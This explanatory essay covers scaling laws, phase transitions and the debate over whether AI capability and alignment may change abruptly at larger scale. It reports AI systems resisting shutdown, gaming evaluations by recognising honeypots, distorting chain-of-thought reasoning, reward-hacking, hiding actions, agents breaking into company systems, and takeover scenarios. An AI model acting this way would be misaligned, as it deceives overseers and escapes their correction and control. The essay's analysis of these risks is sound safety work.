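# Generalisation beyond present model scale, and the possibility of abrupt change in capability and alignment

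## What generalisation, scale and a phase transition mean

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger, and bigger models can do things that smaller ones could not. Generalisation beyond present scale is the problem of using existing models to predict how a much larger one will behave. Machine-learning researchers, physicists and AI safety researchers work on this problem, and they disagree about how much anyone can predict.

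Suppose a developer plans to train a model ten times larger than any before it. The run is expensive and will probably happen only once. Before it starts, the developer can forecast fairly well the model's average error when predicting ordinary text, but can forecast with far less confidence whether the model will be able to break into a computer network, or whether it will still follow its instructions in situations its training never covered.

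### Training, loss and generalisation

Training starts with the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the network one stretch of tokens after another. For each stretch, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out which direction each parameter would have to move to lower the loss, and the training program adjusts them all slightly in that direction, repeating the process a great many times. Programmers choose the learning procedure, but they don't enter facts such as that apples grow on trees, an example from CSET, a policy research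 centre at Georgetown University. They find out what the model can do by testing it after training.

Generalisation is how well a trained model does on inputs it was not trained on. A low loss on the training text is weak evidence of generalisation, because the network could have memorised the text. Developers therefore also measure loss on held-out data, which is text they kept out of training.

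Held-out text normally comes from the same sources as the training text. It tests generalisation within the training distribution, the mix of inputs that training drew on. Inputs that differ in kind from that mix are out-of-distribution, and a good held-out score guarantees nothing about them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the error on a new distribution into two parts:

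error in use = error on the training distribution + cost of the shift

Held-out tests measure only the middle term. The shift can add a very large error. In a toy example from Zhao, the right answer always depends on one feature of the input, but a second feature, which is easier to learn, agrees with the right answer in, say, 95% of training cases. A network that relies on the easy feature scores 95% on every held-out test. If it is then used where the easy feature agrees only 5% of the time, it scores 5%, a drop that its held-out scores could not have predicted.

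Zhao also proves that training data alone, without any assumption about what stays the same, cannot guarantee that a model will generalise to a region of inputs that occurs in use but never in training. The proof uses two rules for the right answer to a yes-or-no question, which agree everywhere outside the region and disagree everywhere inside it. Both rules produce exactly the same training data, so any procedure that learns from those data alone produces the same model in both cases, and under at least one of the rules that model is wrong on at least half of the region. More data of the same kind would not help. The proof applies only where nothing connects the new region to the old one, and in practice a good deal usually carries over.

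The discussion so far is about a model extrapolating to new inputs. The developer in the example also has to extrapolate from small models to a large one, which is a different problem with its own methods.

### What a scaling law forecasts

The main tool is the scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a smooth function of scale: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. The best-known one dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with

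L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the loss added by using a finite network, and B/D^b is the loss added by training it for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

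Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula and two other methods to estimate how large a model should be for a fixed budget of computation (roughly 6ND arithmetic operations). They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and that the big models of the day were too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. As they had predicted before the run, it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

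Put Chinchilla's own numbers into the formula:

- 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94
- ten times both: 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The larger model needs a hundred times as much computation. Since the loss is −ln p, these figures imply that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to about 16.3%. Further scale would not take it past 18.5%.

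*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected these values by recovering 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitting the same formula again, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and because that paper had rounded its exponents enough to bias the predictions. With the corrected values, the two losses are about 1.97 and 1.89, so the tenfold step lowers the loss by roughly 0.09 instead of 0.12. The practical advice still holds, because the new fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla actually used, whereas the old fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best ratio of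 tokens to parameters varies with computation C as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), so it hardly changes with C because a and b are nearly equal.

The curve is less reliable for extrapolation than its smoothness suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that when it is fitted to the runs that used less computation and applied to those that used more, it does worse as the gap widens. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed some curvature, which made projections from very small models disagree with projections from larger ones. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review written for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn warn that scaling "laws" are not laws in the sense of physics, because the exponents can change with how the data were prepared and the form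 of the equation may be an artefact of the fitting. A forecast of loss one factor of ten ahead is reasonably reliable, but a forecast several factors of ten ahead is much less so.

Abilities are harder to predict than loss. The formula doesn't show which abilities a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 would bring. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and its average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, was more than seven points higher. But it scored 46.1% in college physics, up from Gopher's 34.3%, and only 32.0% in college mathematics, down from 37.0%. Some of that may be noise, but nobody could have predicted from the loss which subject would gain twelve points. CSET gives a starker example, in which language models were poor at adding three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, and then their scores jumped. In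 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an "emergent ability" as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and researchers have disputed ever since whether the jumps are genuine.

### Phase transitions, with a magnet as the example

Physicists have an exact vocabulary for changes of kind. Heat an iron magnet and at about 770 °C its magnetism disappears. In a simplified picture each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, and heat shakes them out of line. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that the experimenter varies. The order parameter, the number that summarises the state of the whole, is the magnetisation m, which runs from −1 (all down) to +1 (all up). If each atom feels only the average of all the others, then

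m = tanh((m + h)/t)

where t is the temperature as a fraction of the critical temperature and h is the strength of an outside magnetic field. This one equation contains every case that matters here.

With no outside field, the only solution above the critical temperature is m = 0. Below it, the magnet settles into one of two states, up or down. The size of m is 0.53 at ten per cent below the critical temperature, 0.17 at one per cent below, and zero from the critical temperature upwards. The order parameter changes continuously, but its curve has a kink at the critical point, which makes this a second-order transition. Signs of the transition appear before it happens. Near the critical point, fluctuations grow, larger patches of atoms flip together, and a weak field has an unusually large effect.

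If we keep the magnet cold and vary the field instead, the favoured state switches from down to up as h passes from slightly negative to slightly positive, and m jumps. This jump is a first-order transition. A real magnet can stay in its old state for some time after the field has reversed and then flip, so an observer who watches only m may see very little change before the flip.

If we leave a weak field on (h = 0.01) and heat the magnet again, m is still about 0.3 at the critical temperature and falls smoothly towards zero, with no kink, as the heating continues. Physicists call this a crossover, a change that may be fast but has no critical point.

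Strictly speaking, a finite magnet has only crossovers. Its average properties come from a finite sum over the possible arrangements of its atoms, and each term varies smoothly with temperature, so the properties do too. An apparent kink or jump is a steep stretch that narrows as the number of atoms grows and becomes truly sharp only in the limit of infinite size. A lump of iron has so many atoms that no instrument could detect the difference between its crossover and a truly sharp change.

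Lavie and colleagues review simplified neural networks for which theorists can calculate exactly how error falls as data increase. Real networks are finite too, but if the amount of data and the number of parameters both go to infinity at a fixed ratio, some of these simplified models have a sharp threshold between being unable to learn a task and being able to learn it. This shows that learning systems can have phase transitions in the physicist's sense, but not that any given jump in a commercial model is one. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the phrase more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, applies it to any qualitative shift, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. A developer who hopes for an early warning needs to know whether the change ahead resembles a second-order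 transition, where fluctuations grow first, or a first-order one, where they need not.

### Three senses of "sudden"

People who argue about sudden change in AI often have different horizontal axes in mind.

One is model scale. The researcher compares finished models of different sizes and plots a score against size, as with three-digit addition.

Another is time within a single training run, which researchers follow by testing copies of the model saved during training. Barez and colleagues describe the well-studied case of induction heads, which are components that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B C … A B" the model predicts C. In the models Olsson and colleagues examined in 2022, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became sharply better at using earlier parts of a long text.

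The last is calendar time, which is what regulators and the public experience. A change can be gradual in calendar time but abrupt by the other two measures, or the reverse. An ability that appears over a tenfold increase in computation looks abrupt on the usual logarithmic plot, but if developers triple their computation every year, it takes about two years to arrive. Conversely, an ability that grows smoothly with scale can still take people by surprise in a single week, because a developer has skipped several sizes or somebody has found a better way to use an existing model. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to think step by step. This can make a model much better at mathematics without further training.

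A jump in a test score is also different from a change in the mechanism that produces the score. The standard example is grokking, seen mostly in small networks that learn arithmetic puzzles. The network gets its training examples right early on, fails on held-out ones for a long time, and then fairly abruptly gets those right too. Researchers found that the circuit responsible had been growing gradually throughout the long period of failure. The formation of induction heads is hard to see in the overall loss, which shows only a small bump while they form. The steepness of a curve is therefore weak evidence of whether anything is changing inside the model at that point. Grokking experiments differ from the training of large language models in their data, the number of passes over it, and their settings, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings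 carry over.

### Alignment, superintelligence and three views

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend and acts on the values it was taught. Developers teach those values largely by example, so alignment also depends on how the system generalises. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Zhao describes a small-scale example of how this can go wrong. If raters often prefer the longer of two answers because the shorter one left out something important, the second model may learn to reward length, and the language model ends up padding its answers. As in the toy case, training has then picked up an easy feature instead of what the developer intended.

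A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Forecasting how one would behave means extrapolating both to a model larger than any researchers have studied and to situations unlike those in its training.

There are roughly three views on whether anyone can do this. Some people think that present knowledge does not extend to superintelligence and that an abrupt change may happen there, such as the "sharp left turn" described by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which capabilities generalise far beyond training but alignment does not. Others think progress is continuous enough for developers to handle each problem as it arises, learning from each model how to handle the next. Some researchers believe that science can produce a theory of learning that can predict where abrupt changes will occur before anyone trains the models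 that would undergo them.

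## The case that present knowledge stops short and that a break may come

People who doubt that anyone can forecast how a much larger model will behave make two claims, often together. The first is that nobody can say how models will generalise beyond the scale at which researchers have tested them. The second is that capability or alignment will change abruptly somewhere beyond that scale. A person can accept the first without the second. A pharmacologist who has tested a drug only up to 50 milligrams does not know what 500 milligrams will do, but may have no reason to expect a sudden change in between. Someone who does expect an abrupt change needs to propose a mechanism, because they are making a positive claim about a system nobody has built.

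### No theory of generalisation

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges the limits of present knowledge as chief scientist of OpenAI, which trains some of the largest models. He describes deep learning as largely an experimental science. OpenAI tries to build principled algorithms and make testable predictions, but he regards its large training runs as experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The results also get harder to interpret as models become more capable. Current algorithms add to this difficulty because they improve easily measured abilities faster than abilities that are hard to quantify.

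He divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal someone has set it. Value alignment is whether it holds high-level principles and acts reasonably on them when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or when its surroundings are unfamiliar or hostile. He thinks the fundamental difficulty is generalisation, because smarter models end up in situations less and less like their training, and nobody can be sure how they will apply what they learned.

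Developers have two main ways of teaching values, and Pachocki gives a weakness for each. The first is to score a model's actions against a written specification and reward the ones that comply. This works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own through a computer, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one limit, against manipulating people to get access, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second method is to build on what a model absorbed from its original training text, for instance by steering it towards the well-behaved characters it can already imitate. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its decent-sounding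 reasoning to permit whatever reaches the goal.

Pachocki concludes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. For now, he considers being able to check alignment techniques arguably more important than the techniques themselves. OpenAI's main check has been to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Its evaluations indicate that this check is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

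A chief scientist is well placed to know whether his own laboratory has such a theory. His view that developing one requires stronger AI deserves more caution, because OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher anyway, and some theorists think they can develop a theory without such a system.

None of this is a prediction of a break. Pachocki attributes progress mainly to growing computation and expects the current path to bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones over the next few years. He also considers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, significantly better aligned than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. He worries that alignment may not improve sufficiently faster than intelligence, and this shortfall could develop quite gradually.

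### Tests that models can recognise

If there is no theory, developers have to rely on tests. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that alignment tests are about to stop being informative. Models are becoming so aware of their circumstances, he argues, that researchers are losing the ability to observe them when the models believe nobody is watching. He expects a model given a "honeypot", a fake opportunity to misbehave, to recognise the trick and behave well. Alignment scores would then rise like every other benchmark, whether or not the models are aligned.

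A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the test. If a misaligned model passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to 91%. If a misaligned model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. Passes would also be much more common in the second case, so the published record would look better while the evidence behind it got worse. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

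Selsam suspects that models may already have reached the highest capability at which good results can be trusted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) confirm part of this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, where they show that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But they think researchers can still study the problem directly in current models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new.

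Selsam also makes a prediction elsewhere in his statement. He argues that training gives models goals nobody intended, that models often do extreme things to reach them, and that the power to overcome humanity would open up many new options of that kind. He therefore expects that a model will do something extreme once it realises that humans no longer constrain it. Its behaviour could change abruptly in this way even if its goals stayed the same, because its opportunities would have changed. As with the delayed flip of the cold magnet, an observer might see little warning. His main evidence is the conduct of the rogue agents of 2026, some of which sacrificed themselves for the benefit of the group. He says that nobody would have predicted this, even knowing all the mistakes that led to the attacks. This is decent evidence that training produces unintended tendencies, but weaker evidence about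 what a far more powerful system would do with them.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, commented the same month, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Singh quotes him in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger added that Anthropic is not clearly on track to have one, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He did not explain in the quoted remarks how he reached that figure, so it counts as an informed opinion. The lack of a plan is a gap in alignment methods, and would be just as serious if capability rose smoothly.

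In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem that remains even without a break, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI system to reject catastrophically dangerous options, and they cannot let it fail at this a few times and learn from the failures. Even a slight error in generalisation could be fatal in such a case.

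### The sharp left turn

Soares published the best-known version of the claim that a break may come in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He guesses that at some point a team will have an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would not need to have been trained for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

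Soares thinks very different kinds of training would all lead to such a system because general problem-solving is an "attractor well", like a wide hollow where a ball ends up at the bottom more or less wherever it starts. In his view, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about bags of apples. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "reality hits back" when a belief is wrong. The wrong belief produces wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and training corrects it.

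The well doesn't determine what the system uses its abilities for. Two systems could be equally good at physics and have entirely different aims. If a system's aims fit its training cases but diverge from human values elsewhere, no error shows up during training, so nothing corrects them. Zhao's proof about two rules that agree on all the training data has the same form, but it applies to skills as much as values, since data alone don't guarantee that either will generalise. Soares therefore also has to assume that skills carry over to new situations because the same physics and logic hold everywhere, and that nothing comparable carries values over. *Some Reasons Alignment Doesn't Generalise Well*, a post on the same asymmetry, argues that neural network training's preference for simple solutions helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than "acting aligned". On this account,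 the main danger is that the system's aims diverge from human values, not that it misunderstands what its supervisors want.

Soares also expects the gain in ability to damage any alignment the system had before. He imagines a company that easily trains its AI, in games and simulations, to follow instructions, accept shutdown and leave its surroundings mostly alone. The system then becomes much more capable. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system that reasons well about its goal will find reasons to avoid shutdown. He thinks these reasons will override the trained habit of accepting shutdown, just as learning arithmetic overrides a person's earlier mistakes in sums.

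Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings this served fitness well enough. Later humans became able to understand fitness and could have adopted it as a goal, but instead they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Meanwhile, the greatest airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by any animal, humans included, rose sharply once humans started to build machines. Soares infers that a search process can produce a general intelligence whose behaviour fits the process's criterion at first but departs from it once the intelligence becomes more capable.

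One objection is that every training step could make the system both slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. In a follow-up post, Soares replies that many of the gains in capability will probably not come from training steps. Much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and he expects an AI to pick up abilities in a comparable way, without also picking up alignment. Another objection is that deferring to the operators and avoiding drastic actions may be easy targets that don't require a subtle grasp of ethics. Soares grants that some targets are simpler than others, but argues that nobody knows how to make a system's behaviour depend on the chosen target in a way that survives the change.

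*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement co-written by Soares, cites the board game Go as evidence of how fast the change could be. Within about a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This shows that AI can pass through the range of human ability quickly in calendar time. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, which most of the world's problems lack, and the case is not evidence about whether alignment would fail during such a change.

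Soares uses the picture of a ball rolling into a well, but the argument has no control parameter or critical value. Soares places the turn at a level of generality that nobody knows how to measure, so a developer cannot use the argument to predict whether the next model will reach that level.

### Separate claims inside the argument

A group of AI safety researchers led by Victoria Krakovna separated the parts of the argument in the same year. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list three claims, of which the first has two optional additions:

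- Claim 1: capabilities will generalise far, into domains for which nobody optimised the system.
  - Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in different domains will do so at the same time.
  - Claim 1b (optional): they will do so in a discrete phase transition, and not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: humans will be unable to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and cannot make progress fast enough.

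The argument does not require an abrupt change. The outcome would be the same if capabilities spread over several years, the old alignment techniques failed, and nobody found new ones in that time. Evidence that capability grows smoothly therefore counts against claim 1b and weakens one argument for claim 3, but does not affect claim 2. The claims are not independent, because a faster transition makes people more likely to fail to intervene. Multiplying a separate probability for each claim would therefore not give a sensible estimate.

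Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how an abrupt change might happen while every ingredient improves steadily. Suppose a system gets better at many skills but lacks one that most of its plans depend on, such as an understanding of its own situation: that it is an AI, that people are training it, and how they will use it. When it gains that understanding, it can suddenly use many abilities it already had. In other mechanisms, the system learns outside the training that developers control. It might write notes to itself and build on them, or find a general way of learning that works faster than training does. Alignment methods that adjust parameters would then no longer act on the source of the new abilities.

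### Whether evolution is a good guide

The argument's only real example is evolution, and critics have focused on it. According to Byrnes, Quintin Pope's reply, *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), contains two objections.

The first is that evolution differs too much from the way people train AI. Byrnes agrees, and proposes a different analogy. The human genome is like the code that sets up a learning system, and a person's learning between birth and adulthood is like training. Evolution is at most like an outer search in which engineers try various settings for the code. On this view, the human brain was never trained on inclusive genetic fitness. It was trained on signals such as pain, sweetness and company, and people still respond to those. If so, we can learn little from the history of contraception about whether a system will keep a goal on which developers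 trained it directly.

Pope's other objection is that human abilities jumped because humans began passing ideas to one another at a far higher rate than any other animal, which let knowledge build up over generations. Language models already have this advantage because they learn from an enormous stock of human writing, so Pope does not expect a second jump of the same kind.

Some writers dispute what happened in the human case. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that evolution did fairly well, since humans are numerous, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread beyond Earth. Byrnes thinks the disagreement has no answer, because evolution had no goal against which to judge the result. Present human behaviour would satisfy some goals that fit the ancestral record and violate others.

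These replies remove most of the support that the analogy with evolution seemed to give Soares's prediction. Soares also argues on general grounds for the well and the missing pull towards human values, so the replies do not refute his proposed mechanism, but they leave it with less evidence.

### Whether values carry further than skills

AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the mechanism itself and reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He observes that people constantly write about their values, so a model that learns to predict text learns a great deal about them. He adds that judging whether an outcome is good is simpler than bringing it about. In explaining this side of the debate, Byrnes gives an example of a preference that covers something far beyond his ability. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly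 against anyone making one.

Millidge also argues that if a system cannot tell how good an unfamiliar option is, it can assume the option is bad and avoid it, and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such safe default, because the system has to explore in the right places to make progress. An aligned system could therefore stay cautious beyond the limits of its training while its skills failed.

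Much of this concerns whether a model can know human values, and the two sides hardly differ on that. Soares expected models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He doubts that such knowledge will govern what a powerful system does, just as humans understand genetic fitness without pursuing it. The argument from caution has a similar gap, since it depends on the cautious judgement controlling the system's actions and on the system correctly recognising which options are unfamiliar. A system that learned to reward length in place of quality, like the answer-scoring model in Zhao's example, could be confident and wrong. A system that treats everything new as bad also can't do original research, which is exactly what developers want AI for. Experimenters have begun to measure whether trained values keep control of behaviour in new conditions.

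### Learning without new training data

Steven Byrnes, who draws on neuroscience in his work on AI safety, thinks each side is right about a different kind of system. In his view, the important difference is whether the AI can keep learning indefinitely without people supplying new data and sorting good ideas from bad.

Byrnes writes that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. He names three ingredients: they generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and accumulate results so that new ideas can build on earlier ones. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, could do this because the rules of chess determine exactly who won. AI can do something similar in mathematics when a program checks its proofs. Humans can do it without such a checker, in law and business strategy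 as well as mathematics, because they have a sense of whether ideas fit together, and that sense improves with use. Byrnes accepts Pope's point that language models already share in human ideas, but replies that this covers only the first ingredient, generating ideas.

A system with all three would change its own circumstances. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be genetically fit. She gives them a learning brain and sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar, tests them in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and people who take drugs to suppress the appetite she designed. Humans had made this new world themselves, one discovery after another, and the drives that had worked in the test environment now led to behaviour she hadn't foreseen.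 Their skills still worked, because experiments and logic work in any orderly world, but they had no equivalent test for whether their new ways of living matched Ev's purpose.

In systems that people supervise closely, by contrast, a person can approve or reject each new option, so the system's preferences can keep up with its abilities. People used language models this way when Byrnes was writing, and he thinks this explains much of the optimism. He considers it a mistake to extrapolate from this to future systems. Developers could also hope that a system's good motives will persist while it learns alone, an approach he considers neither safe by default nor doomed. Or they could build the desired goal into the system explicitly, which Ev did not do. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about this too, because the goal would have to survive an unlimited series of new ideas and there is no precedent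 to learn from.

The transition Byrnes describes does not depend on scale. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, and all the gains since then came without bigger ones. He doubts that further scaling of the methods in use in early 2025 would produce this kind of learning, and expects it to come from a new algorithm or training method. He distinguishes this from AI systems designing better AI systems, the route that worries Hubinger. If he is right, no curve of loss against model size would show where the change lies. He thinks the change will probably be more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

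His description of what AI lacks is now partly out of date. When he wrote, AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but in September 2026 Selsam wrote that models were already leading to breakthroughs in mathematics. However, Selsam also describes the models as frozen once training ends and able to learn only superficially after that, so on Selsam's account they still lack lasting accumulation.

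### What would change Soares's mind

Soares anticipated the objection that his view could not be refuted, and described evidence that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model. So could AI passing certain capability thresholds without a left turn, although he couldn't specify the thresholds in advance and only hoped to recognise them when they came. A full superintelligence that had made no left turn would settle the question, but too late to be useful.

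He was more definite about what would not change his mind. He thinks good answers to moral questions are no evidence either way, and he expects models to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, which will falsely reassure people. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later defence of his argument, adds that the argument is about particular mechanisms and doesn't depend on any observation that capabilities have so far generalised better than alignment. He admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected was already available by 2022, so people who doubted him then would probably go on doubting until it was too late.

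The claim of a break is hard to use as a forecast. Soares expects a long run of well-behaved models before the break, and his critics expect the same if there is no break, so observing one does little to decide between them. Byrnes's version gives researchers more to look for, because they could recognise a system that keeps its own discoveries and builds on them, possibly for a year or two before it had advanced very far. They could give a weak system of that kind a set of values, let it learn alone for a long time, and compare its behaviour before and after.

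## The case that progress is continuous, and how its forecasts have fared

Many of Soares's critics expect a long series of models, and they think this makes the problem manageable. Each new model would be a modest step from the last, so developers could notice failures while they are still small and correct them before building the next one.

Two researchers quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* hold this view with different degrees of confidence. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times, learn from it and still be fine, because no single new model will give anyone a decisive lead. He says new models cost too much and improve too slowly during training for that to happen, and that progress so far has been extremely smooth. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment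 team at Anthropic, makes the more modest claim that the company can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models.

Researchers can study failures before they arise on their own. They build "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, which are toy settings where they try to make a real model misbehave and then test whether a fix works. They are also learning to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods for this had worked better than he expected.

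But Leike also says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet, and Greenblatt expects a lot to break down once they are far beyond human level. Like Selsam, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are particularly likely once AI systems become more powerful than humans and have more options, including hiding what they do. Capability could rise smoothly through that point and the problems could still appear suddenly, just as a runner who gets slightly faster every month starts winning races in the month she overtakes her rival.

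### Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's comparisons of answers, made an influential case for continuity in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). The dispute was then about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a limited effect on the world to transforming it. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

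Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that someone will build a worse version of a very powerful AI first, because a worse version is easier to build. The second is that the worse version would have almost as big an impact. If both are true, weaker systems will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the strongest ones arrive. Christiano thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

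AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* comes to a similar conclusion from the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record was rising by 2 points a year, an invention that put it 20 points above the trend would be a ten-year jump. Large jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and AI Impacts has found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to them, although it considers the question open.

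Christiano thinks the best argument against his view that progress is continuous comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees, a "worse version" of humans, have brains quite similar to ours but can do almost nothing of economic value. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or for scientific progress, whereas developers will select their almost-human AI for both. He answers several other objections by pointing to an intermediate step. For example, he argues that someone will train a smaller model before training one large enough to produce a leap, and that a weaker AI will improve itself earlier and more slowly than a stronger one.

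Yudkowsky grants the first premise and rejects the second. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. He adds that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in playing strength even though it added very little to existing AI technology. He also argues that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will do nothing suspicious, because it would be caught. If it improves slightly and can hide everything, it can act, so a small change in ability completely changes its behaviour.

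Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to stop weaker systems from affecting the economy much, so world output would stay on trend until a catastrophe. The economic evidence so far fits this better than it fits Christiano's definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Output is a poor measure of capability, though, because a company can take years to reorganise around a tool, whether the tool became good enough overnight or improved steadily.

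### Gradual progress and a high risk

Someone can expect gradual progress and still think the risk is very high, as Christiano now does. In the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in November 2026, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that humans could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He adds that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number.

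Christiano's near-term estimates are also high. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarised him as giving a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

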